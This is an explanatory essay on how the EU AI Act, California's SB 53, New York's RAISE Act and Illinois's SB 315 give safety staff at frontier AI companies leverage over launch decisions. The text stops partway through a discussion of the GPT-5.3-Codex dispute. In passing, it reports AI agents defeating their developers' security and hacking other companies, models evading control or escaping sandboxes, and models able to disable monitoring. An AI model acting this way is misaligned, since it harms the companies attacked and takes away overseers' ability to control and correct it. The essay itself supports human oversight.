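# How AI safety laws can give leverage to safety staff inside AI companies

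## Safety staff and the laws that now bind their employers

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) enacted laws for the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laws require these companies to assess whether a model could contribute to a disaster, write down how they will handle that risk, and report serious incidents to a public authority. A fairly small group of employees at each company does most of this work, and the laws may give them more influence in arguments with the rest of the company.

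Safety staff are the employees whose job is to assess or reduce severe risks from their company's models. Some test whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. Others build systems that monitor AI agents, study how training produces deception, or write the safety report that accompanies a release.

Safety staff normally act as advisers. They can recommend a delay, but an executive with a product to ship usually sets the launch date. Their budget competes with the budget for training the next model, and researchers need computing power as much as money. If a manager overrules them, they often have no regular way to reach the board. They lack standing, which is a recognised right, based on a rule rather than a manager's goodwill, to be consulted, to receive information or to object.

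The best-known examples come from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Two months later the Washington Post reported complaints from employees that the company had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had cut no corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. These accounts concern only one company and come partly from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and arrangements differ between companies. OpenAI's board later gave a safety committee the power to delay releases, but a company can take back a power it grants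 voluntarily.

Leverage matters most where a few employees are worried and their leaders are not. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described this case in 2025 in a set of plans ranked by how much political will they assume. Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement, Plan B assumes a committed US government, and Plan C assumes a leading company willing to give up much of its lead over competitors for safety. In Plan D, the leading company does not take the danger very seriously in practice, and only a small group inside it does. That group can't count on persuading anyone, so it needs to know what it can ask for even if its leaders remain unconvinced.

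### The AI Act and the Code

The EU's AI Act is the oldest of the four laws and the only one that covers much more than frontier models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a product-safety law for AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies without needing national laws to implement it. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

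Article 55 requires a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, could not fine anyone for ignoring the duties until it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

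In November 2025, the Commission proposed later dates for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal did not change the dates for Article 55.

Article 55 imposes a duty to "assess and mitigate" risks, but it does not specify how many tests an engineer must run or who must sign off on the results. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, adds detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the AI Office, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on successive drafts. Its Safety and Security chapter, called "the Code" here, turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments, including commitments on how companies allocate responsibility and resources internally.

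Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by all of Article 55. Under the Act, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has harmonised technical standards. A provider that does not follow one must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a provider in that position compare its own measures with the Code and explain the gaps.

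Departing from the Code is not in itself illegal, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest proof that it is obeying Article 55 and gives the AI Office an obvious place to start asking questions. The Code therefore gives safety staff less leverage than a statute listing the same measures would, but much more than a voluntary pledge with no statute behind it.

### California: SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed a more demanding bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed the earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill because it set stringent standards by model size without enough regard to whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose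 report appeared in June 2025, and Wiener based the narrower SB 53 on its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, but the state does not set the company's risk thresholds. California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) states that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Legislators wanted to make the reporting mandatory and uniform. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the rules. SB 53 is also partly an employment law, because a separate part of it, in the state's Labor Code, protects certain employees who report dangers.

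Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, as a way to regulate when evidence is limited. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, or act too late if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on officials being able to do that checking, and Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

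On 9 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed two bills meant to add that capacity. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. Neither bill creates a working inspection system immediately. The register is due by 1 January 2029, Xinhua noted, and unregistered people may carry out the audits it covers until that date.

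Nine days later the governor ordered state agencies to move faster. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet. It also asks for advice on several amendments to the state's safety laws, including placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, having outsiders check the documents companies must file, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

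The advice came on 18 November and went further than the order had asked. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown of a model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

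These recommendations are still proposals, and as of December 2026, SB 53 appears unchanged since Newsom signed it. Today a safety employee in California can point to what the company promised in its framework. If the recommendations became law, the employee could also point to state-set standards that the company did not write and cannot revise.

### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, with changes she had negotiated. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the second bill was introduced on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027,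 so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

The amendment brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53. It replaced New York's test for a large frontier developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that has written its framework for California has therefore done most of the work New York requires.

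New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in some ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, with power to write further rules, including new reporting requirements. In the long run, that power could matter more than anything now in the text, because the office can tighten the law without going back to the legislature. But the act contains no whistleblower protection of its own, which is a serious gap for safety staff. New York will demand much the same documents from companies as California does, but the act gives an employee who thinks a document is false no specific protection for speaking up.

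### Illinois: the same template, with an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act copies much of its language from California's law, including the employee protections and the definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk. It takes the 72-hour deadline from New York's law, along with a disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state. Illinois requires them to renew the statement every year, and New York every two years. The employee protections and the disclosure requirement take effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to keep a framework and undergo audits take effect a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

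Unlike the other two state laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the law's framework and transparency requirements. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which compared the three laws, calls this audit a first for American state AI law. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

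In that report, the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. An outsider will therefore have to state in writing whether the people in charge of safety have any actual power. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has a comparable requirement. The requirement does not oblige the company to give those people more authority if the auditor finds that they have too little. It also covers only senior personnel, so the assessment may not cover a junior researcher whose warnings are ignored. Still, a head of safety who has asked for years for a say over releases could show the board the auditor's assessment.

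Illinois's other additions are smaller. Companies must provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form. They may follow a federal standard instead of the state's own rules only if that standard also includes independent audits, which is a stricter condition than in the two earlier state laws. Connecticut has enacted a narrower law which, Wilson Sonsini notes, adopts comparable employee protections modelled on California's. Its ban on retaliation has been in force since 1 October 2026.

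These laws resemble one another for a political reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. This limits what the laws can do for safety staff, since legislators mostly wrote down what the more careful companies were already doing. The laws help staff most at companies that were doing less, or that might otherwise stop following these practices. It is not yet clear whether Congress will replace the state laws with a federal one.

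### Which risks the laws cover

The state laws share a definition that works like a checklist. Under SB 53 a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of these things:

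- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. New York's version may differ slightly. Morrison Foerster treats the definitions as the same, but Wiley Rein quotes New York's third case as also requiring the evasion itself to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requirement makes the definition partly circular.

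The words "single incident" narrow the law considerably. Suppose a model helps criminals run a hundred thousand small frauds that together cost $2 billion. The total is well over the threshold, but unless a lawyer can present the frauds as one incident, the risk falls outside the law. The same goes for a slow change, such as a gradual loss of public trust in what people read.

The AI Act defines systemic risk more loosely and much more broadly. Under Article 3, it is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of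 deaths or dollar amount of damage. The Code makes it more concrete by naming four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The state laws cover risks similar to the first three, but nothing similar to manipulation.

This difference affects which worries an employee can tie to a legal duty. If a researcher finds that a model is dangerously good at shifting political opinions, the company must assess that risk under the Code, but it probably isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 53's definition is easier to apply once a danger clearly fits it. A biosecurity specialist in California doesn't have to persuade anyone that the company should consider whether a model could help with a pathogen, because the statute already covers that risk.

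The table lists the kinds of duty each law imposes. Where the European column mentions the Code, the commitment binds only companies that have signed it.

| Kind of duty | AI Act and the Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Code: write it, follow it, give it to the AI Office | Write, publish and follow it | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
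| Report on each new model | Code: to the AI Office | Published by the time of release | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with machine-readable summaries |
| Responsibility and resources | Code: assign both | Describe internal governance in the framework | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with an auditor's assessment |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay; the Code sets deadlines | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
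| Risks from internal use | Code: part of the risk assessment | Regular summaries to the state, by default quarterly | Quarterly summaries to the state | As SB 53 |
| Staff who raise concerns | EU Whistleblower Directive | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | None of its own | As SB 53 |
| Outside checks | Code: external evaluators, with exceptions | Describe the use of third parties | As SB 53 | Yearly independent audit |

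## How a duty on the company can become leverage for its staff

These duties fall on companies, and public authorities enforce them. None of the laws lets a safety researcher stop a launch. For example, under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that fails to follow its own safety framework. But the act creates no private right of action, so an employee who learns of the failure cannot sue over it. Any influence that staff gain from these laws is therefore indirect and comes from what their employer could lose by breaking them.

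### Standing, authority, leverage and capacity

Standing is the right to be consulted, be informed or object. It is weaker than formal authority, which is the right under the company's own rules to make or block a decision. Leverage is the ability to change a decision because refusing the request would leave the decision-maker worse off. Safety capacity is the people, time, computing power, information and authority that the company as a whole can use to find and reduce risks.

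A team can have some of these without the others. For example, a company might require product managers to consult its biosecurity team before every release. The team reads the plans and explains at the launch meeting that the safeguards are weak, but the head of product launches anyway. The team has standing but no authority, and it has no leverage either, because the head of product faces no consequences for overruling it.

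Suppose a safety team can delay a launch until it finishes testing, but another department controls all the computing power, so the team can't run its tests. The team can't explain what it is waiting for, and the delay looks more arbitrary each day to the people who want to release the model. After a week or two, the team will probably approve a model it has barely examined.

A large, well-funded research group can also have no effect on releases. It may publish careful papers on how models deceive their users while the people who decide on launches never read them. The group has most of what makes up safety capacity, but without standing or leverage it can't use what it knows to shape a decision.

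A legal duty could give safety staff a routine kind of leverage, which even a junior employee could use every few months without threatening anyone. A well-known researcher can have leverage without such a duty if their resignation would make the news, for as long as the threat to resign is believable. But they can only resign once, and most employees aren't well known enough for their resignation to make the news.

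### The argument in five premises

For a duty on the company to help its safety staff in this way, five things have to be true:

1. The duty covers this company and this model.
2. What the duty requires matches something safety staff want.
3. The company needs those staff in order to comply.
4. Its leaders expect non-compliance to cost more than compliance.
5. What the company builds in order to comply also reduces risk.

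Staff need the first four premises to get any leverage from the duty. The fifth determines whether using that leverage makes anyone safer.

A law can apply to a company without covering the model its staff are worried about. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The European threshold is 10^25, a tenth as much. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to do a full risk assessment under EU law, while its California framework doesn't have to cover that model. SB 53 can also cover models that the EU law doesn't, because it applies to internal use. Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the AI Act regulates models on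 the EU market, so it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only for its own research. An employee who cites a law that doesn't cover the model will have to rely on persuasion.

If the second premise is false, the company can obey the law in full and still give its safety staff nothing they asked for. A team might want slower training, or more research into why models deceive, and no state law requires either. Papadatos notes in AI Frontiers that companies that follow the Code still decide for themselves how to categorise risk and how much of it is acceptable. Companies also set their own thresholds under SB 53. A researcher who thinks a threshold is too high will therefore struggle to argue that it is unlawful.

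The third premise concerns dependence, which organisation researchers have long studied. In 1971, Hickson and four colleagues published a theory of why some departments have more say than others. Under this theory, a department has power if it can cope with uncertainty, if nobody else can easily do its work, and if its work is central to what other departments do. They tested it on the departments of small breweries and packaging factories, and Hickson recalled clear results in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989). Later support was weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, surveyed and interviewed 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version.

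Even as a rule of thumb, the theory helps show what a safety law changes. If a company can't lawfully release a model without a risk report, and can't write an honest report without test results, the people who run the tests become central to the launch. They also help resolve a new uncertainty about whether the company is about to break the law. But a law may not make those particular people hard to replace. If a consultant can write an acceptable report from public documents in two weeks, the company can comply without its safety team, and the team gains little leverage.

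Leaders might also understand the duty and still decide to break it. The fourth premise depends on what they expect when they decide, including how likely they think it is that anyone will check. Papadatos worries that companies whose spending already far exceeds their revenue may treat fines as a manageable expense. But the European Commission's enforcement powers also include demanding access to models and recalling them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

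If only the fifth premise fails, safety staff win their arguments but the danger stays the same. The company hires more safety staff and gives them a budget, but they spend it on producing documents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether the reports SB 53 requires will "drift toward boilerplate". This could be worse than having no law if the company takes its best evaluators off testing to write those reports.

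### How a duty acts inside a company

A safety law first changes the job of the company's lawyers. Without one, a general counsel has little professional reason to care how long a biosecurity test runs, and some reason to prefer that nobody writes their doubts down. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central section of SB 53, requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the safety team tells the general counsel that the company is about to skip a step in that framework, it becomes the counsel's job to prevent a breach of the law. The counsel can also usually reach the chief executive the same day, which a researcher often can't.

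Company lawyers are limited allies for safety staff because their client is the company. A lawyer who insists that the company run a test it promised may later advise it to promise less. A cautious lawyer may also suggest that staff raise concerns in meetings rather than by email.

The closest precedent may be corporate privacy. American privacy law was largely weak and confusing on paper, as critics said. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had identified as leaders in the field. The privacy debate had earlier centred on notices and consent forms, but they found a growing emphasis on preventing violations of consumers' expectations. They attributed the change to the Federal Trade Commission's emergence as a privacy regulator, advocacy groups, pressure from markets and the media, and the rise of privacy officers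 as a profession. This suggests that a fairly weak law can matter if a company also employs people whose job is to work out what it requires. The evidence is limited because the interviewees were the field's leaders describing their own work, and interviews can't separate the effect of the regulator from the effect of bad press.

Written warnings also give staff leverage, because they make it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know about a problem. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company publishes a finding that its model gives no meaningful help with pathogens, but an evaluator had emailed the release team a week earlier to explain that the test was broken. The email would make it much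 harder for the company to argue that its statement was reasonable. A manager who receives such an email therefore has a reason to deal with the problem before the launch.

The company still doesn't have to agree with a warning. It can ask another expert to review the complaint, record why that expert disagrees, and publish the statement with a reasonable claim to good faith. But someone qualified will at least have looked at the problem. A specific warning, such as "The test used a version of the model that refuses most biology questions", is much more useful than a general one, such as "I'm worried about bio", because it raises a point the company needs to answer.

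Under the Code, a warning can also reopen a decision after a model's release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that has signed it to update its report on a model if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. A detailed memo from the company's own evaluators could supply those grounds.

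Approval requirements bring in executives who might otherwise stay out. A signatory to the Code may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must justify that conclusion in detail and describe how the company decided to go ahead. Under the Code, a framework or report counts as "confirmed" only after it has received the approvals the company's own procedures require. An executive who would ignore an email about a safety concern may read more carefully before approving a document for a regulator, and may want to hear from the people who ran the tests. But neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a named executive to certify the result personally, so a company can give the decision to a large committee in which nobody feels especially responsible.

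A duty also lets safety staff point to the company's commitment instead of relying on their own judgment. If an evaluator says "I think we should test for longer", colleagues can reply that the evaluator is too anxious or always wants more time. Anyone can check a claim like "We promised to test for 20 days and we've done five". A junior employee can make that claim as effectively as the head of safety, and it takes less courage than giving a personal opinion.

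Papadatos emphasises in AI Frontiers that the Code also makes companies define their risk tiers in advance, whereas they might otherwise use their discretion around the time of a launch. People agree more readily that a dangerous result should stop a release when no release is imminent.

### Three more weeks of testing

Suppose a company plans to launch a new model next Tuesday. Five employees are testing whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen. They have had the final version for five working days. Engineers retrained the model's refusals late in development, and on the third day of testing the team found that some reworded questions get past them. The team doesn't yet know how much the model's answers would help a novice. Its lead asks for three more weeks.

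If no law applies and the company has promised nothing, the chief executive decides, mostly on the advice of the head of product. The team lead can say that the testing is incomplete, the early result is worrying and the potential harm is enormous. The head of product can say that the last model caused no trouble, a competitor is launching on Thursday, and the company can watch for misuse after release and fix any problems it finds. All of this may be true. The chief executive has to weigh a delay whose cost the finance department can estimate against a danger that five people can't yet measure. The chief executive might grant the three weeks if worried enough about the danger, but otherwise will probably allow only the weekend.

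In another version of this example, the same people are in California in 2026, and their company has published a framework. The company based it on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for an imaginary developer that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based on the Code and SB 53. The company added its own promise that a qualified team will test the final version of any new frontier model for biological risk for at least 20 working days before release. The Code gives that minimum as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. The team has used five of those days, and the three extra weeks would provide the other fifteen.

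The chief executive still decides, but the team lead can now send the general counsel and the head of product a one-page memo that quotes the promise, gives the number of days completed and describes the problem with the refusals. They can see that the company is fifteen days short even if they disagree with the team's estimate of the danger.

The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, which gives the general counsel a problem. The report has to summarise the risk assessments, their results and the other steps the company took to fulfil its framework. If the company launches on Tuesday, it can admit in the report that it stopped the test after a quarter of the promised time, which would be a public confession that it broke its framework. Or it can write the report so that readers assume the test was complete, which would be a misleading statement about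 compliance, made when the team lead's memo was already in the files.

The head of product has several replies left, and some are good ones:

- The company could give the model to a few outside testers on Tuesday. SB 53 does not count this as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.
- It could argue that the model is only a small update to an existing one, so the promise about new models doesn't apply.
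- It could amend the framework and reduce 20 days to five. SB 53 allows this, but the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and would have to explain why five days became enough in the week of a launch.
- It could launch anyway and accept the risk of a penalty.

In the first version of the story, the team lead had to persuade the chief executive to delay. Now the head of product has to persuade the chief executive to break or rewrite a public promise, probably against the general counsel's advice. The team may not always win, but a three-week delay is now the easiest course to defend, and the company may give the team more computing power to keep the delay from growing to five weeks.

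The outcome depends heavily on the wording of the testing promise in the framework. If the company had promised only "appropriate testing before release", the general counsel could reasonably conclude that five days was appropriate, and the team would be in much the same position as in the first version. The promise also gives the team only time to test. If the team finds after 20 days that the model gives serious help with a pathogen, it needs another commitment in the framework about what the company does with such a result.

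### Can management give the work to someone else?

After losing three weeks, the head of product may decide to avoid another such delay. Next time the company could move the testing to a group inside the product department, or hire a contractor known for quick and reassuring reports. Because the duty falls on the company, it can choose who carries it out. In Hickson's terms, the law has made the work central but hasn't made these five people hard to replace.

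The Code partly addresses this. It requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. The team must also get adequate time, computing power, staff and engineering support, so a more obliging team would have the same claim to the 20 days. The company must tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave the team, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more, and these disclosures would make a badly rushed test fairly easy to spot.

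An expert with a PhD who wants to please management could still take the full 20 days and describe an ambiguous result as reassuring. The Code also requires independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, so a company that picks a compliant internal team risks being contradicted by outsiders. But this requirement can also weaken the original staff's position, because it gives management access to other people who can do their jobs.

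The objection is stronger in California, because SB 53 sets no qualifications for the people who assess the risk. The old team's protection comes mostly from its memos, which stay in the company's files after the team has moved elsewhere. If management removes people just after they warn about a model, it may also face a retaliation claim and awkward questions about the launch.

So management can often get around an employee by reassigning their work, but it is harder to eliminate the work. This gives safety staff a strong reason to help draft the framework, long before any dispute about a launch. They can ask the company to specify which role runs each test, what qualifications that person needs and how many days the test must last. Those terms would still apply if the staff were replaced, unless the company was willing to change them publicly.

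## Safety frameworks that a company must follow once it has published them

In California, staff who want such terms in writing need to get them into the company's safety framework. Until 2026, a company that broke a promise in its framework risked little more than bad press, but now the Attorney General can sue it.

### What SB 53 requires

In section 22757.12 of SB 53, the California Legislature listed ten subjects, and a company's framework must describe how it approaches each of them:

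1. taking account of national standards, international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
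6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

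The company must address every subject, but the section doesn't require a particular approach. For example, the company must describe how it uses outside testers, but it could probably comply by writing that it hires them when it sees a need.

The sixth subject, which is easy to overlook, is how the company decides that a modification to a frontier model is substantial. The company must report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and a head of product who wants to call a new model a small update will look at this definition first. Safety staff could propose requiring a new report for any update that raises a model's score on a hacking test by a set amount. If they leave the definition to the product department, it may cover very few updates.

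The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish and justify the new version, but the statute doesn't make clear which version binds it in the meantime. A company might argue that it can change a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on each new model with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its risk assessments, including how far third-party evaluators were involved. It can put this information in a system card, the safety report that companies usually publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety,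 but it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Frontier developers may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whatever their revenue. Large frontier developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks.

The good-faith exception covers only statements. The California Legislature made a company's failure to follow its own framework a separate violation, without that exception. A company that honestly misreads its framework may therefore avoid a penalty for what it told the public but still be penalized for not following the framework.

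New York copied these duties from California, but its oversight office can add reporting and publication requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could perhaps make companies publish the result of every assessment they promised, which would make missing assessments much easier to notice.

### Whoever drafts the framework writes the rule

SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own, so each company is bound by what it wrote in its own framework. If a biosecurity researcher gets a one-sentence testing commitment into the framework, California can enforce it, even though the law itself doesn't require that testing.

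Safety staff have a good chance of helping to draft the framework, because the company's lawyers can't write it alone. Lawyers can write the parts about annual reviews and redactions, but a threshold for dangerous help with virology has to come from someone who knows what a novice would find difficult, and that person is probably on the safety team. The best times for safety staff to ask for something are therefore the first draft and the yearly review, when the company needs their knowledge.

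Drafters also need to think about who could notice a breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

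When there is no auditor, a company's promise is more useful if it commits the company to doing something in public. Only insiders can tell whether a company kept a promise to "consider" the risk that a model escapes its control, but anyone can check whether it published a promised rating of that risk for each model. Both of the public allegations against OpenAI described below came from a small nonprofit that compared the company's published promises with its published system cards.

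### Precise promises and vague ones

The same rule gives a company a reason to promise less. Before SB 53, a company could win some praise for a bold commitment and later abandon it with little consequence. Now a specific promise creates much more legal risk than a vague one, so a careful general counsel will want to replace "will" with "may" wherever possible.

Compare two clauses that a company might write about models its own employees use:

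- "Before more than 100 employees can use a model that has reached our High level for hacking, we will test whether it can disable our monitoring, and we will publish the result within 30 days."
- "We apply appropriate safeguards to internal use of our models, taking account of their capabilities."

An employee can find out whether the company is following the first clause by looking up how many people have access, asking for the test and checking the website. The company could break that clause by accident, which worries its lawyers. It could hardly break the second clause unless it had no safeguards at all. An employee who thinks the safeguards are too weak has to argue about what is appropriate, and the company's leaders decide that.

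Real frameworks mix specific commitments with vague ones. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company commits to deciding every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, which is easy to check. But it also says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which gives an employee no commitment to point to. It commits not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but mostly leaves the acceptable level to what it calls a holistic judgment.

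Some vagueness in a safety framework is reasonable. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and a framework that names a particular test could oblige staff to keep running it long after every model passes, which would satisfy the rule without improving safety. A sensible clause would specify who must act, on which models and by when, but let a named expert choose the test and record the reasons. Companies also need some room to set ambitious goals before they know how to reach them.

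But a company can be strict about process without specifying how good the result has to be. In 2025 an AI Lab Watch post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised OpenAI's main safety policy for describing the kinds of safeguards the company would use but not how sure it had to be that they worked. According to the post, this meant the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

There is some evidence that companies are promising less. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The finding could mean that legal liability discourages promises, but competition could also explain it, because companies in a race find a promise to pause harder to keep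 as their models get closer to the red line.

The duty to justify material changes counteracts this slightly, because a company that weakens a published clause must do so publicly. The duty has no effect on a company whose clauses were vague from the start.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its framework began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity, a level that triggers extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. The model had succeeded in 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but couldn't rule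 it out.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment it had promised. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and if it is good at hacking, it could switch off the systems the company uses to watch it.

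The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For each capability level, one column describes the possible harm and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI requires. For High cyber capability, the required safeguards include protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The harm column, however, begins its explanation of these protections with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", and then describes how a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the way the company handles every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

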